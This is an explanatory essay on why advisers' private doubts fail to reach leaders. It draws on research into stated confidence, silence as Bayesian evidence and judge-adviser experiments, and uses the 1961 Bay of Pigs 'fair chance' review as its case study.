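# When Advisers Keep Their Doubts from High-Stakes Decision Makers

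## What it means for an adviser's doubts not to reach the decision maker

Presidents, generals and managers of space launches decide on plans they have no time to study in detail, so they rely on advisers to judge how likely those plans are to work. Sometimes an adviser thinks a plan will probably fail and the decision maker never finds out. Suppose a leader is considering a landing on a defended coast. His adviser privately gives it a 30 per cent chance of success, but at the meeting she says that it "could work". Although she has said nothing false, the leader, who already likes the plan, takes this as support and goes ahead without knowing that she thinks it will probably fail.

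The 30 per cent is her *private assessment*, what she thinks is likely, as shown in her notes, memos or private conversations with colleagues. Her *stated confidence* is how sure she sounds to the leader, in words, numbers or manner. Leaders can act only on stated confidence, and they tend to assume that a more confident adviser is better informed, which psychologists call the confidence heuristic.

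Whether the 30 per cent is accurate is a separate question. *Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, so a well-calibrated adviser's claims made at 70 per cent come true about 70 per cent of the time. If a general gives himself a 70 per cent chance of winning a battle and loses, he may have judged badly or had bad luck. As *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) points out, the usual way to find out is to check many such judgements together. Similarly, a plan with a 30 per cent chance of success succeeds about three times in ten, so a single success or failure doesn't prove whether the adviser who expected it to fail was a good judge.

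### Lying, silence, softening and sincere overconfidence

When people ask why nobody warned the leader, they often fail to distinguish between advisers who lie about their doubts, stay silent about them, soften them, or are sincerely overconfident. Only the first three kinds have private doubts.

*Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition of lying, which is saying something one believes to be false with the intent to deceive. Some philosophers dispute the intent requirement, but with or without it, the adviser with the 30 per cent plan isn't lying when she says the plan could work, because she believes it could. She would be lying if she said she expected it to work. She may still be deceiving the leader, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) treats the definitions of lying and deceiving as separate questions.

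An adviser can keep a doubt from a decision maker by staying silent, without saying anything false or misleading. *Self-censorship* is an adviser's choice not to voice a doubt she has. An adviser whom the leader's staff keep out of the meeting hasn't censored herself, because she didn't choose to stay silent.

Softening is harder to identify, because the adviser does say something. Fischer, in *Cultural Variability in Crew Discourse*, gave 157 American airline pilots eight written incidents and asked what they would say to correct the other pilot's mistake. Captains correcting first officers mostly gave commands, such as "Turn 30° right." First officers correcting captains mostly hinted, with remarks such as "That return at 25 miles looks mean", which refers to a storm on the weather radar. First officers were more direct when the risk was high, but they still mostly hinted. Among 376 European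 pilots, the gap between the ranks was smaller, and one group of first officers switched mainly to commands when the risk rose.

Hints can work. When Fischer asked another 63 pilots to rate the different phrasings, they judged hints effective and commands less so. But these pilots had just read a description of the incident, so they knew what each hint was about. A captain who hasn't noticed the storm has to work out more of the hint's meaning.

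How listeners interpret a hedge depends on what they expect from the speaker. Harris, Corner and Hahn (2013), in *James is polite and punctual (and useless)*, explain why faint praise can lower someone's opinion of its subject. The listener notices that stronger praise is missing and infers that the speaker had none to give. By that logic, "could work" ought to alarm a leader whose adviser says "will work" whenever she believes it. If he thinks she never commits herself, he'll learn almost nothing from the phrase.

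An adviser who is sincerely overconfident looks the same to a leader as one who is hiding doubts. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* analyses survey answers from 1,894 military and civilian officials, who each estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements to which they gave a 90 per cent chance were true 58 per cent of the time. The officials answered quickly, and they presumably work harder on real decisions. The article also cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by a Canadian intelligence unit, which found the unit underconfident. But an official who sincerely gives a 90 per cent estimate has no hidden doubts to reveal, so he will give the leader the same estimate if asked in private.

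### Where a doubt gets lost

Between the adviser's head and the leader's decision there are several places where things can go wrong.

- **The adviser doesn't voice the doubt.** Employees are often reluctant to pass bad news up the hierarchy, according to Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), and fear of how the boss will react is one reason among several.
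- **The adviser voices it vaguely.** "Could work" belongs here, and so do most of the first officers' hints.
- **The adviser tells the wrong person.** Knoll et al. (2021) define employee silence as withholding concerns "from someone who could effect change". An adviser who complains to a colleague over lunch and says nothing to the leader is silent on this definition, however loudly she complains.
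- **An intermediary edits it out.** The adviser writes "probably, though the evidence is thin", and the summary that reaches the leader has only "probably".
- **The leader hears the doubt and overrules it.** This isn't a failure of advice. The adviser has done her job, and if the plan then fails, the fault lies in the leader's judgement or in luck.

From outside, an overruled doubt and a lost one can be hard to tell apart, since the leader makes the same decision either way.

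An intermediary who drops a caveat (a qualification that tells the reader how far to trust a judgement) may often have forgotten it rather than left it out on purpose. *The Transmission of Reliable and Unreliable Information* (Graeber, Noy and Roth, 2025) reports online experiments with more than 5,000 people. Some participants listened to a one-minute economic forecast and recorded a voice message passing it on. They were paid according to how closely their message reproduced the original's effect on listeners. Other participants heard either the original or the passed-on version. The researchers varied what the forecast predicted (a rise or a fall) and how reliable it sounded, then measured how much of each difference survived. Retelling removed 34 per cent of the effect of the prediction and 91 per cent of the effect of its reliability, so unreliable forecasts sounded more reliable than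 they were and reliable ones sounded less so.

When the researchers asked them afterwards, the people passing on the message remembered well how reliable the forecast was, and they rated its reliability as important as the prediction itself. But it didn't come to mind while they were talking. When the recording screen carried a prominent reminder to mention both, they conveyed the reliability just as well as the prediction. Strangers retelling economic forecasts are in a very different position from a staff officer who wants the plan approved, and his motives could make the omission worse. Still, the experiment shows that a caveat can disappear in one retelling even when nobody wants it to.

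### What a leader can infer from silence

Now suppose that the leader puts the plan to five advisers and none of them objects. How reassured should he be?

Start with simple assumptions. Before the meeting the leader thinks the plan as likely to be bad as good, so the odds are 1:1. Every adviser doubts a bad plan and none doubts a good one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, then has this form:

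odds that the plan is bad, after the meeting = odds before × (chance of five silences if the plan is bad ÷ chance of five silences if it is good)

If a leader thinks a plan is as likely to be bad as good, and none of five advisers voices a doubt, the chance that it is bad depends on how often doubters keep quiet. If the plan is good, nobody has a doubt to voice, and the chance of five silences is 1. If it is bad, all five have doubts. When doubters keep quiet 80 per cent of the time, the chance that all five do so is 0.8 to the fifth power, or 0.33. The odds that the plan is bad are then 0.33:1, a 25 per cent chance, which should still worry the leader. A leader who sat through the same meeting but assumed that doubters stay silent only 10 per cent of the time would calculate 0.1 to the fifth power, or 0.00001, put the chance of a bad plan near 0.001 per cent, and feel nearly certain that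 the plan was good.

In *Silence that may kill* (2012), 1,751 aircrew members reported staying silent in half of the episodes in which they could have spoken up. That figure relies on their own recollection, and the rate in a cabinet room could be quite different. If advisers with doubts also stayed silent half the time, five silences would leave a 3 per cent chance that the plan is bad.

Silence is evidence only if it is more likely under one hypothesis than under the other. If doubters never spoke, all five advisers would be silent whichever hypothesis was true, and their silence should not change the leader's odds. *The Epistemic Weight of Silence* (Young, Madsen and Yousefi, 2023) tested whether people reason this way. Its 325 participants read dialogues in which a politician ignored a question about whether a tax reform had worked, and judged whether it had. They took the silence as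 a sign that the reform had not worked when the politician would have liked to answer yes, and more so when the politician was the finance minister, who would know, or when the question came in a parliament where lying was illegal. A model based on Bayes' rule, using a second group's starting assumptions, accounted for 98 per cent of the variation in average answers across the eight dialogues. So people can draw sensible conclusions from silence when they have a fair picture of the silent person's motives and knowledge. The leader who assumes a 10 per cent silence rate does his arithmetic correctly but is wrong about how often his advisers keep their doubts to themselves.

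He may also be wrong to multiply. Raising 0.8 or 0.1 to the fifth power assumes that, when a plan is bad, the doubters' decisions to speak are independent, meaning that they don't affect one another and have no common influence. Advisers in one room are nearly always influenced by the same things, since they all know what the leader wants and can all see that nobody else is objecting. The table keeps the 1:1 starting odds and varies the independence assumption.

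| How doubters behave | Chance of five silences if the plan is bad | Chance that the plan is bad after five silences |
|---|---|---|
| Each silent 80% of the time, independently | 0.33 | 25% |
| Each silent 50% of the time, independently | 0.03 | 3% |
| Each silent 10% of the time, independently | 0.00001 | 0.001% |
| As in the row above, but with a 1 in 10 chance that something silences the whole room | 0.10 | 9% |
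| All silent together 80% of the time, otherwise all speak | 0.80 | 44% |

A 1 in 10 chance that the room is silenced multiplies the optimistic leader's figure by about 9,000, and inviting more advisers barely lowers it. In the last row, silence from five advisers is no more informative than silence from one.

If advisers are fallible, silence from more of them can be less reassuring. Suppose each adviser doubts a bad plan 60 per cent of the time and a good one 30 per cent of the time. There is still a 1 in 10 chance that something silences everybody, and otherwise doubters speak up nine times in ten. If four advisers all stay silent, the chance that the plan is bad falls from 50 to 28 per cent. If ten stay silent, it is 42 per cent, and with twenty it is almost 50. Even a good plan should draw a few objections from twenty people, so when none comes, the most likely explanation is that something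 has silenced everybody, and then the silence is not evidence about the plan.

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same pattern in police line-ups. They assumed that one line-up in a hundred is biased, in which case witnesses pick the suspect 90 per cent of the time whether or not he is guilty. Starting from even odds, no number of unanimous witnesses then raises the probability of guilt to 95 per cent. They also cite an old Jewish rule under which a defendant went free if the judges condemned him unanimously. A sceptical reply, also titled *Too good to be true*, describes the line-up result as hard to believe and suggests that it may depend heavily on an independence assumption. The result does depend on the model. Gunn and colleagues note that if the evidence keeps some of its accuracy in the faulty state, certainty eventually rises again as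 more evidence comes in. An adviser who would object even when the others are cowed is therefore valuable to the leader, because her silence is still informative.

### How private doubts become known

The best evidence of what advisers privately thought is a document from the time, such as a memo, diary entry, recording or letter to a friend, because its author didn't yet know how things would turn out. But officials sometimes write memos to protect themselves, and a memo proves only that someone had a doubt, not that the doubt reached the decision maker. According to a press report, *Kennedy View on Cuba Aired*, the historian Arthur Schlesinger said that President Kennedy never saw a memorandum in which Chester Bowles, then under secretary of state, strongly opposed the 1961 landing in Cuba. The memorandum is good evidence of what Bowles thought, but the report's only evidence that Kennedy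 never saw it is Schlesinger's word.

Anonymous reporting can't be influenced by hindsight when it appears before the outcome is clear. But readers can't check whether the unnamed official was in the room or what he stands to gain, so it's best to treat such accounts as provisional until a document or a named witness supports them.

Memoirs written after a failure deserve the least trust, even when the writers are honest. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) examined memories of predictions about President Nixon's trips to China and the Soviet Union. Before he left, participants estimated the chances of various outcomes, such as a meeting with Mao. After the trip, as Bernstein et al. (2016) recount, the researchers asked them to recall those estimates, and people who had thought the meeting unlikely remembered having thought it likely. The participants showed this hindsight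 bias even though, unlike former advisers, they had no reputation to protect. In late 1962, an aide asked Kennedy to let an author see the files on the Cuban landing. Kennedy refused and, according to Time's *Bay of Pigs Revisited*, added that "we want to tell that story ourselves," which two of his staff later did.

After a disaster, advisers who had doubts will say so in their memoirs, and many who had none will write the same, so the claim is only weak evidence that an adviser had doubts. An admission that reflects badly on its author, such as "I had doubts and kept quiet", deserves more weight than "I warned them". Advisers who privately expected a plan to fail and then watched it succeed have little reason to mention their doubts, so historians mostly hear about the doubts that came true.

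## Experiments on how much stated confidence sways people

Psychologists can test how much an adviser's stated confidence matters by changing how sure she sounds and keeping the rest of her advice the same. Most use a *judge-adviser experiment*. One person, the judge, makes an estimate, hears advice from another person, the adviser, and then makes a final estimate. The judge alone decides, and often earns more money for being accurate.

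### Measuring how far advice moves people

To see how much the advice influenced the judge, researchers calculate the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

Suppose a leader gives a landing a 70 per cent chance of success, his adviser tells him 30 per cent, and he lowers his estimate to 58. He has moved 12 of the 40 points between their estimates, so the weight of advice is 0.3. It would be 0 if he had ignored her and 1 if he had adopted her figure.

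People often give advice too little weight. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* says their estimates would be more accurate if they gave it more, but argues that the usual measure, weight of advice, misses part of what advice does. Suppose the leader expects the landing force to need ten days to take its objective, and an adviser he respects says eleven. His best guess hardly changes, but he may now feel much surer of it. In the paper's experiments, agreement from a good adviser barely moved people's best guesses but made them significantly more confident. Since most people are overconfident to begin with, this can leave them worse off. A leader who already likes a plan is in this position when an adviser seems to support it, and his weight of advice would not show the harm.

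### Why trusting confident people often works

The confidence heuristic, deferring to whoever sounds surer, can be sensible. *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge* (Pulford, Colman and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of two friends, Ava and Ben, who are choosing between restaurants. Ava's sister has eaten at both, while Ben knows nothing about either. If Ava sounds surer, Ben will probably get a better meal by deferring to her, even if she never mentions her sister. Thomas and McFadyen, who proposed the heuristic in 1995, showed mathematically that it leads to good joint decisions when both people want the same outcome and each sounds as sure as the evidence warrants. It doesn't apply when a used-car dealer confidently promises that an old car will last another five years, because the buyer knows that the dealer wants a sale.

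A president's adviser is somewhere between Ava and the dealer. She wants the country to do well, but she may also want a promotion or a bigger budget for her department.

Pulford and colleagues tested whether confidence helps people persuade others when it reflects stronger evidence. In their first experiment, 28 pairs of students tried to pick a suspect from nine photographs. On most trials, one student had a computer-made picture that closely resembled the suspect and the other had one that didn't strongly resemble anybody. They could talk but couldn't show each other the pictures, and each student's pay depended on both students' choices. Better evidence made students more confident, and their confidence helped them persuade their partners. The effect was much larger when the researchers replaced the faces with geometric shapes. It was about as strong over instant messaging as face to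 face, so the students seem to have conveyed their confidence mainly through words rather than tone of voice or expression. Students with strong evidence also tended to suggest an answer first, and going first may itself have been persuasive.

In 2001, Sniezek and Van Swol found that judges who trusted their advisers took more advice and felt more confident after using it (recounted in *Trust is a two way street*, 2025). In a 2005 follow-up, Van Swol and Sniezek compared five things that might lead a judge to adopt an adviser's answer: the judge's trust, the adviser's confidence, the adviser's accuracy, how well the two knew each other, and whether the judge set the adviser's pay. When they considered all five together, only the adviser's confidence predicted whether the judge adopted the answer.

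None of this proves that confidence misleads people. In the 2001 experiments, advisers earned rewards when the judge got the answer right, so they had good reason to be honest about how sure they were. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) point out in *Cheap talk and credibility* that the advisers' confidence also tended to go with accuracy. It is sensible for a judge to rely on such advisers. To find out whether confidence sways people when it shouldn't, researchers have to separate it from accuracy.

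### Advisers who sound surer than they should

*Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers* (Price and Stone, 2004) reports three experiments in which students compared two fictional financial advisers who estimated the chances that various stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated. The other favoured the same direction for each stock but was about 15 percentage points more confident, saying 80 per cent, for example, when the first said 65. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks. According to a press release from Wake Forest University, where Stone worked, two thirds of the participants said they would rather hire the overconfident adviser. Participants also thought that he knew more and, in the third experiment, that he had been right more often.

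A less damning explanation is that the students may have scored the advisers stock by stock. The extreme adviser's number was closer to what happened on each of the 18 stocks that both advisers got right, and further away on the other six. A student who scored them this way would have seen the extreme adviser do better on three stocks out of four, without noticing how far off he was on the rest. Sah and colleagues raise a version of this objection, and add that the students apparently had no money at stake. Price and Stone themselves suggested that people might prefer extreme forecasts because they are easier to tell apart.

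If clients reward confidence, advisers who compete for clients would presumably learn to show more of it. Radzevick and Moore tested this in *Competing to Be Certain (But Wrong)* (2011), with advisers who tried to sell their advice. The advisers were overconfident, and their overconfidence helped them sell. They were even more overconfident when they competed with other sellers, even in a study where some advisers were better than others.

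*Humans prefer cockiness to expertise*, a New Scientist report reposted by Crossing Wall Street, gives more detail on the design of what seems to be the same research. Customers were guessing people's weights. Before buying advice, they could see how confident each adviser was, but not which weight the adviser had chosen. The more confident advisers found more buyers from the start, and advisers' answers became more precise as the game went on. This escalation disappeared when each customer only had to decide whether to buy from a single adviser. In later rounds, customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong, but their preference for confidence outweighed this. Marketplace's *It's not what you say* (2009) reported that people "overwhelmingly" choose confidence first, but didn't mention that customers tended to avoid advisers who had been wrong.

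A president's advisers also compete for his attention. In *Strategic disinformation outperforms honesty in competition for social influence*, Kurvers, Hertz and colleagues used game theory to work out what two advisers should do if each wants the attention of the same client. The best strategy was to tell the truth when favoured by the client and to lie when ignored. Lying is a gamble that offers little to an adviser who is in favour, but an ignored adviser has little to lose by trying it. The model assumes that advisers are purely self-interested, whereas real ones may care about what happens to the country.

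Radzevick and Moore's advisers might have sincerely believed their own sales talk. Van Zant (2021), in *Strategically Overconfident (To a Fault)*, looked for a difference between advisers' private assessments and their stated confidence. Across four experiments and a survey of professional advisers, he found that advisers expressed more overconfidence than people who made judgements only for themselves. They deliberately expressed more confidence than they had when they knew that others would assess their competence and when looking competent served their interests. Van Zant found that neither self-deception nor a sincere wish to be helpful explained this exaggeration.

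His advisers kept overstating their confidence even after the people they advised punished them for it. If that holds outside the laboratory, a leader who gets angry at one confident mistake may not get more honest estimates next time. He might do better to make his advisers worry less about looking competent in front of him.

### When a confident adviser turns out to be wrong

The *calibration hypothesis* is the main rival to the confidence heuristic. It holds that people give advisers credit for confidence only when it is warranted, and that confident advisers lose credibility once others discover their mistakes. In a 2007 study, Tenney and colleagues asked people to judge hypothetical eyewitnesses in a court case. Before any errors came to light, participants found a confident witness more credible than a hesitant one. When both witnesses turned out to be mistaken, participants found the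 confident one less credible.

Both hypotheses predict that people who know nothing of an adviser's record will assume that confidence is a sign of accuracy. They differ on what happens once people can check the adviser's accuracy, and Sah and colleagues designed two experiments to test this.

In the first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, guessed strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders. They then received advice from a fictional adviser who they believed had seen the whole body. Some advisers were about 95 per cent confident on average and others about 30 per cent. Some were right about all the first five photographs and others were wrong about all five by 20 to 40 pounds. Participants learned the true weight after each photograph.

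With this clear feedback, participants rated advisers less credible for being confident and wrong. On a five-point credibility scale, advisers who were always wrong scored 2.23 if confident and 2.84 if hesitant, while accurate advisers scored 4.00 if confident and 3.67 if hesitant. Participants also moved further towards the advice of accurate advisers, giving it an average weight of 0.84, compared with 0.54 for inaccurate ones. Confidence had no clear effect on this weight.

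The second experiment, with 377 participants, varied whether people could find out how accurate the adviser was. Some were told for free after every photograph, some were never told, and some could give up one lottery ticket to find out. They could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table gives the average weight of advice.

| Feedback on the adviser's accuracy | Confident adviser | Hesitant adviser |
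|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Available for one lottery ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 |

When participants had no feedback, they moved almost all the way to the confident adviser's figure, whether it was right or wrong. With free feedback, the gap between confident and hesitant advisers was small enough to be due to chance. But Sah and colleagues tested each condition separately, so their results don't prove that the gap was smaller with free feedback than in the other two conditions.

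Participants who could buy feedback did so only about 22 per cent of the times it was offered. Of those with a confident adviser, 35 per cent bought it at least once, compared with 53 per cent of those with a hesitant one. Checking confident advisers less is a bad habit, because a confident adviser who is wrong does more damage than a hesitant one. Participants in this group didn't rate confident advisers as significantly more credible, but they still followed them more. A leader might honestly say that an adviser's manner doesn't impress him and still be swayed by it.

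The design has two problems. First, each adviser was either always right or always wrong, so participants gained nothing from paying attention to how confident the adviser was about a particular photograph. *Do humans recalibrate the confidence of advisers* (Stanciu and Fiser, 2022) suggests that this is why calibration affected people's ratings but not their estimates. Second, Sah and colleagues' formula counted how far participants moved their estimates but not the direction, so someone who distrusted the adviser and moved away from the advice would have counted as persuaded. The weights for inaccurate advisers may therefore be too high.

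### Why leaders rarely find out who was right

According to *Overconfidence over the lifespan*, large amounts of practice with immediate, unambiguous feedback can reduce overconfidence. Weather forecasters get this kind of feedback because they find out the next day whether they were wrong, and they have hundreds of forecasts to compare. But most people's feedback is "spotty, delayed, and biased". The article gives the example of police officers, who become more confident with experience that they can spot a liar.

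Decisions about wars and invasions are an extreme case. If a leader rejects a plan, he never learns whether it would have worked, and if he approves it, the result may take years to become clear, and the adviser may have left by then. He will probably also have changed the plan along the way, so the adviser can say he didn't carry out the one she supported. Predictions are also often too vague or too full of conditions for anyone to say whether they came true, as Sah and colleagues note about political candidates and consultants.

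Even clear results wouldn't help much if there were only a few. Suppose a leader has an adviser who often says she is 90 per cent sure. He thinks she is equally likely to be well calibrated or overconfident, and that if she is overconfident, such claims come true only 60 per cent of the time. If she says she is 90 per cent sure a plan will work, and it does, the odds that she is well calibrated become 0.9 to 0.6, so the probability rises from 50 to 60 per cent. He would need eight such successes in a row to be more than 95 per cent sure that she is well calibrated. A well-calibrated adviser would have only a 43 per cent chance of such a run, and few leaders approve eight comparable operations on one person's advice.

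So for most big decisions, the leader is like the participants who got no feedback. He can get some information in other ways, such as asking how the adviser's smaller predictions turned out, but this takes time, and he is least likely to do it when she sounds certain.

Without feedback, people can learn about an adviser by noticing how often she agrees with them when they feel sure. *The Role of Decision Confidence in Advice-Taking and Trust Formation* reports that when the two people's errors were independent, participants correctly learned how accurate and how well calibrated their advisers were, whether or not they ever saw the right answers. When the adviser tended to make the same mistakes as the participant, the lack of feedback distorted the participant's trust. A president and his staff read the same intelligence reports and often share a view of the world, so he may come to trust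 the advisers who share his errors.

### Knowing the record and still not using it

Even if the leader has a good record of his advisers' past confidence and accuracy, he would still have to adjust what they tell him. Stanciu and Fiser explain how with the example of two classmates, Anna and Emma, who each scored 70 per cent in a maths test. Anna had expected 100 per cent and Emma 60. Now you need help with an equation. Anna says she is 90 per cent sure that she can solve it, and Emma says she is 70 per cent sure. Anna overestimated her test score by 30 points and Emma underestimated hers by 10. Anna's real chance of solving the equation is therefore probably about 60 per cent and Emma's about 80, so Emma is the better person to ask.

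Stanciu and Fiser had 60 online participants watch two fictional players guess which of two pictures showed a certain alien, over 120 rounds. In each round the players stated their confidence, and participants then saw the right answer. After every 30 rounds they also saw a summary of each player's accuracy and average confidence. In the main test, both players were right equally often, but one was well calibrated and the other was overconfident or underconfident. Participants then placed 60 bets without seeing the pictures, and the players disagreed on every bet. On about a third of the bets, the player who stated more confidence was not the one more likely to be right.

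Participants did not correct for each player's calibration, although Stanciu and Fiser had predicted they would. Calibration had some effect, since sounding surer gave a player more influence only if that player was also well calibrated. But participants fell short of the correction that the Anna and Emma example calls for, even though the game was simple and gave them far more feedback than any president gets.

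They made another mistake that seems just as relevant to a leader with divided advisers. Once participants had chosen whom to follow, they based their own confidence on how sure that player was and ignored how sure the other one was. If one general is 80 per cent sure that a plan will work and another is 95 per cent sure that it won't, a leader who sides with the first should be worried by the second's certainty. A leader who made the participants' mistake would be as confident as if the second general were barely sure.

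### Do people dislike uncertain advice or unsure advisers?

Work by Gaertig and Simmons suggests that whether admitting doubt hurts an adviser's influence depends on what she is unsure about. A forecaster can be quite certain that a baseball team has a 57 per cent chance of winning. She then conveys that the game's outcome is uncertain without sounding unsure of herself.

Chicago Booth's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* describes studies in which participants rated advisers who gave sports predictions. Participants preferred confident advisers to unconfident ones, but they rated advice given as a probability or a range at least as highly as a definite prediction.

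Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, later tested whether people act on uncertain advice as well as approve of it. In 12 studies with 17,615 participants, people predicted sports results, Covid deaths or other people's preferences, and then saw an adviser's best guess. For example, half might read that two football teams would score 45 points in total, while the other half would also read that there was a 75 per cent chance of a total between 30 and 60. In most studies, participants then chose whether to submit their own prediction or the adviser's, with a bonus for accuracy.

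In 11 of the 12 studies, people followed the advice more often when it came with the range, although in some of them the difference wasn't statistically significant. This may be because a range helps people notice when their own guess is unreasonable. For example, someone who predicted 70 points can see that the adviser thinks this is unlikely.

The result is encouraging for an adviser with doubts, but the studies leave out part of her problem. In ten of them the advice came from a statistical model, so participants had no reason to suspect that timidity or career concerns had shaped it. They also had no reason to want the total to be 45 points. An adviser who tells a president that his favourite plan has a 30 per cent chance of success is giving uncertain advice and bad news together, and these studies tested only the effect of uncertainty.

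*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) suggests that the confidence heuristic is less universal than it looked. People who tend to think reflectively saw moderately confident advisers as more expert than highly confident ones, except when the situation itself was very certain. In Price and Stone's third experiment, by contrast, students who scored higher on "need for cognition", a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, tended to like the extreme adviser more. Enjoying thinking and being reflective aren't quite the same trait, but it's hard to say from these results which kind of leader would be least swayed by a confident adviser.

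*The Role of Adviser Confidence during Advice-Taking* (Woo, 2025) reports ten experiments with mixed results. Five tested whether people care if an adviser's wording suits the kind of uncertainty involved, and participants paid little attention to the match. Three others varied how clear the evidence was. When the evidence was clear but the adviser was hesitant, participants often became less confident even though the adviser agreed with them. This happened most consistently when the adviser was an expert and much less sure than they had been. Hesitant agreement can therefore make people reconsider, if they notice the hesitation. Woo's participants could compare the adviser's confidence with evidence in front of them, which is harder for a leader who hears "could work" about a plan he has no time to study.

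### From students to presidents

The participants and stakes in these experiments were very unlike those in a cabinet room. More than 90 per cent of the participants in each of Sah and colleagues' two studies were students, and they competed for $100 prizes. Stanciu and Fiser offered a performance bonus of £1, and Pulford and colleagues paid an average of £7.44.

Some of the differences should make presidents harder to sway than students. A president usually knows his advisers and can question them, whereas the experimental advisers mostly delivered a line of text and couldn't be asked anything. He can also ask for a second opinion or have his staff check the numbers. And he has much more to lose than a student who could win at most two lottery tickets, so he should be more willing to pay for information.

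Other differences make the president's position worse. However hard he tries, he can't find out whether an adviser is right about a war that hasn't happened. His advisers have careers at stake, so they have stronger reasons to overstate their confidence than strangers on the internet do. And unlike a student guessing a stranger's weight, he may badly want a particular answer.

Field studies could show which differences matter most, but they are rare. Van Zant explains that researchers can seldom measure real advisers' overconfidence objectively, and that even a recording of a conversation wouldn't reveal what the adviser privately believed. His survey of professional advisers gets closer to real advice than the experiments do, but it doesn't record what they told their clients.

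The evidence gives good reason to expect that leaders, like other people, will rely more on an adviser's confidence when they can't check her record. But it doesn't show how much more, so a weight of 0.93 shouldn't be applied to a president. It also can't establish whether confidence persuaded a particular leader. The adviser who sounded certain may also have been the one who agreed with him, and even a full transcript of the meeting might not show which mattered.

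## The Bay of Pigs, 1961: a weak endorsement read as approval

In April 1961 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) landed about 1,400 Cuban exiles at the Bay of Pigs, on Cuba's south coast, to overthrow Fidel Castro. The agency had started planning under President Eisenhower. President Kennedy, who took office that January, approved the landing on condition that American forces stayed out of the fighting. The exiles were to hold a beachhead while other Cubans rose against Castro. On 16 April, hours after giving his final approval, Kennedy cancelled a second air strike on Castro's airfields. The next morning Castro's remaining planes sank the ships carrying most of the exiles' ammunition. The uprising never happened, and the brigade collapsed within three days. *Kennedy and the Bay of Pigs*, a Harvard teaching case (Bates and Rosenbloom, 1998), reports that 114 exiles died and 1,189 became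 prisoners.

Afterwards Kennedy wondered why nobody had warned him. Several people had serious doubts beforehand, and some of them had put those doubts in writing.

### What "a fair chance" meant

In late January Kennedy asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, to review the CIA's plan, which then called for the exiles to land near Trinidad, a town close to the Escambray mountains. In their review of 3 February, printed in the State Department's *Memorandum From the Joint Chiefs of Staff to Secretary of Defense McNamara*, the Chiefs said the air strikes should work if they surprised Castro and if the CIA was right about his air defences. The landing should succeed against light opposition, but supplies would be inadequate against "moderate, determined resistance". The Cuban army could eventually destroy the beachhead unless there was a popular uprising or the exiles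 received more troops. The Chiefs also admitted they were judging the exiles' fighting ability from second- and third-hand reports. They still concluded that the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success".

An annex to the review uses the phrase more narrowly. The exiles had three objectives: to invade, to hold a beachhead long enough to set up a government and inspire uprisings, and to join the guerrillas if they lost the beachhead. The Chiefs thought the force "should be able to" achieve the first and third. They used "a fair chance" only for the second, which depended on the Cuban public. In the annex, then, "fair" describes the objective the Chiefs were least sure of, but in the summary it describes the whole plan.

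Brigadier General David Gray, who wrote the review, later said he had meant it as a warning. He told Peter Wyden, whose history of the invasion appeared in 1979, that the Chiefs had put the odds at about three in ten and expected readers to take "a fair chance" to mean "not too good". Friedman (2019), in *War and Chance*, compares Gray's use of "fair" to a C grade on a test. In 1977, Gray was still troubled that he hadn't insisted on figures (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*).

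The well-known three-in-ten figure is uncertain. The review contains no percentage, and Gray gave his to Wyden about 15 years after the invasion failed, when hindsight could have lowered it. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* repeats another version, from Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting*, in which the review's author had 25 per cent in mind. Other witnesses disagree about what the Chiefs thought. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, told an inquiry in May 1961 that he had known they considered the plan unlikely to work. But David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, told the inquiry when asked how he had understood the phrase that the plan "should have accomplished the mission". If the Chiefs had privately agreed on three in ten, Shoup either wasn't part of the agreement or had forgotten it. The evidence that Gray had doubts is therefore stronger than the evidence that the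 Chiefs shared a particular number.

Bates and Rosenbloom say the CIA's lack of organisation shocked Gray's committee, which gave the Chiefs a somewhat pessimistic evaluation. The Chiefs toned this down before the review left the Pentagon. They saw themselves as briefing officers, the role they had played under Eisenhower, and thought it would be impertinent to volunteer opinions on another agency's operation. Kennedy's new officials didn't know the Chiefs saw their role this way and took the lack of criticism for approval. Kennedy had been president for two weeks and had little idea how the Chiefs sounded when they were enthusiastic.

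Kennedy came to believe that the Joint Chiefs had endorsed the plan, and complained after the invasion that they "had just sat there nodding, saying it would work". He was less trusting at the time than this suggests. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, which covers the official records on Cuba, describes him pressing for alternatives when he discussed the Chiefs' review with his advisers on 8 February. Meanwhile, the CIA quoted the review's phrase "fair chance" in a paper supporting the invasion. The phrase was vague enough for people on both sides to believe that the military agreed with them.

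Hearing "30 per cent" might not have changed Kennedy's mind. McNamara apparently understood that the Chiefs thought the plan would probably fail, and he supported it anyway because he believed the United States would never get a better opportunity to overthrow Castro. Kennedy might have reasoned the same way, but he would at least have known that the plan was unlikely to succeed.

### Warnings that got lost after the review

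A more precise estimate was no more effective as a warning. In late February the Chiefs sent three officers to inspect the exiles' training camp in Guatemala. Newspapers had already described the camp, and the officers put the odds against surprising Castro at about 85 to 15. Without surprise, they reported, the invasion would fail, because a single plane with a heavy machine gun could sink most of the ships. If they were right on both points, the chance of success was at most 15 per cent, half of Gray's figure. Yet the Chiefs told Kennedy that the plan "could be expected to achieve initial success". They had some grounds for optimism, since the officers' findings on training, equipment and morale were generally positive. Bates and Rosenbloom think the Chiefs didn't believe that losing surprise was a serious danger.

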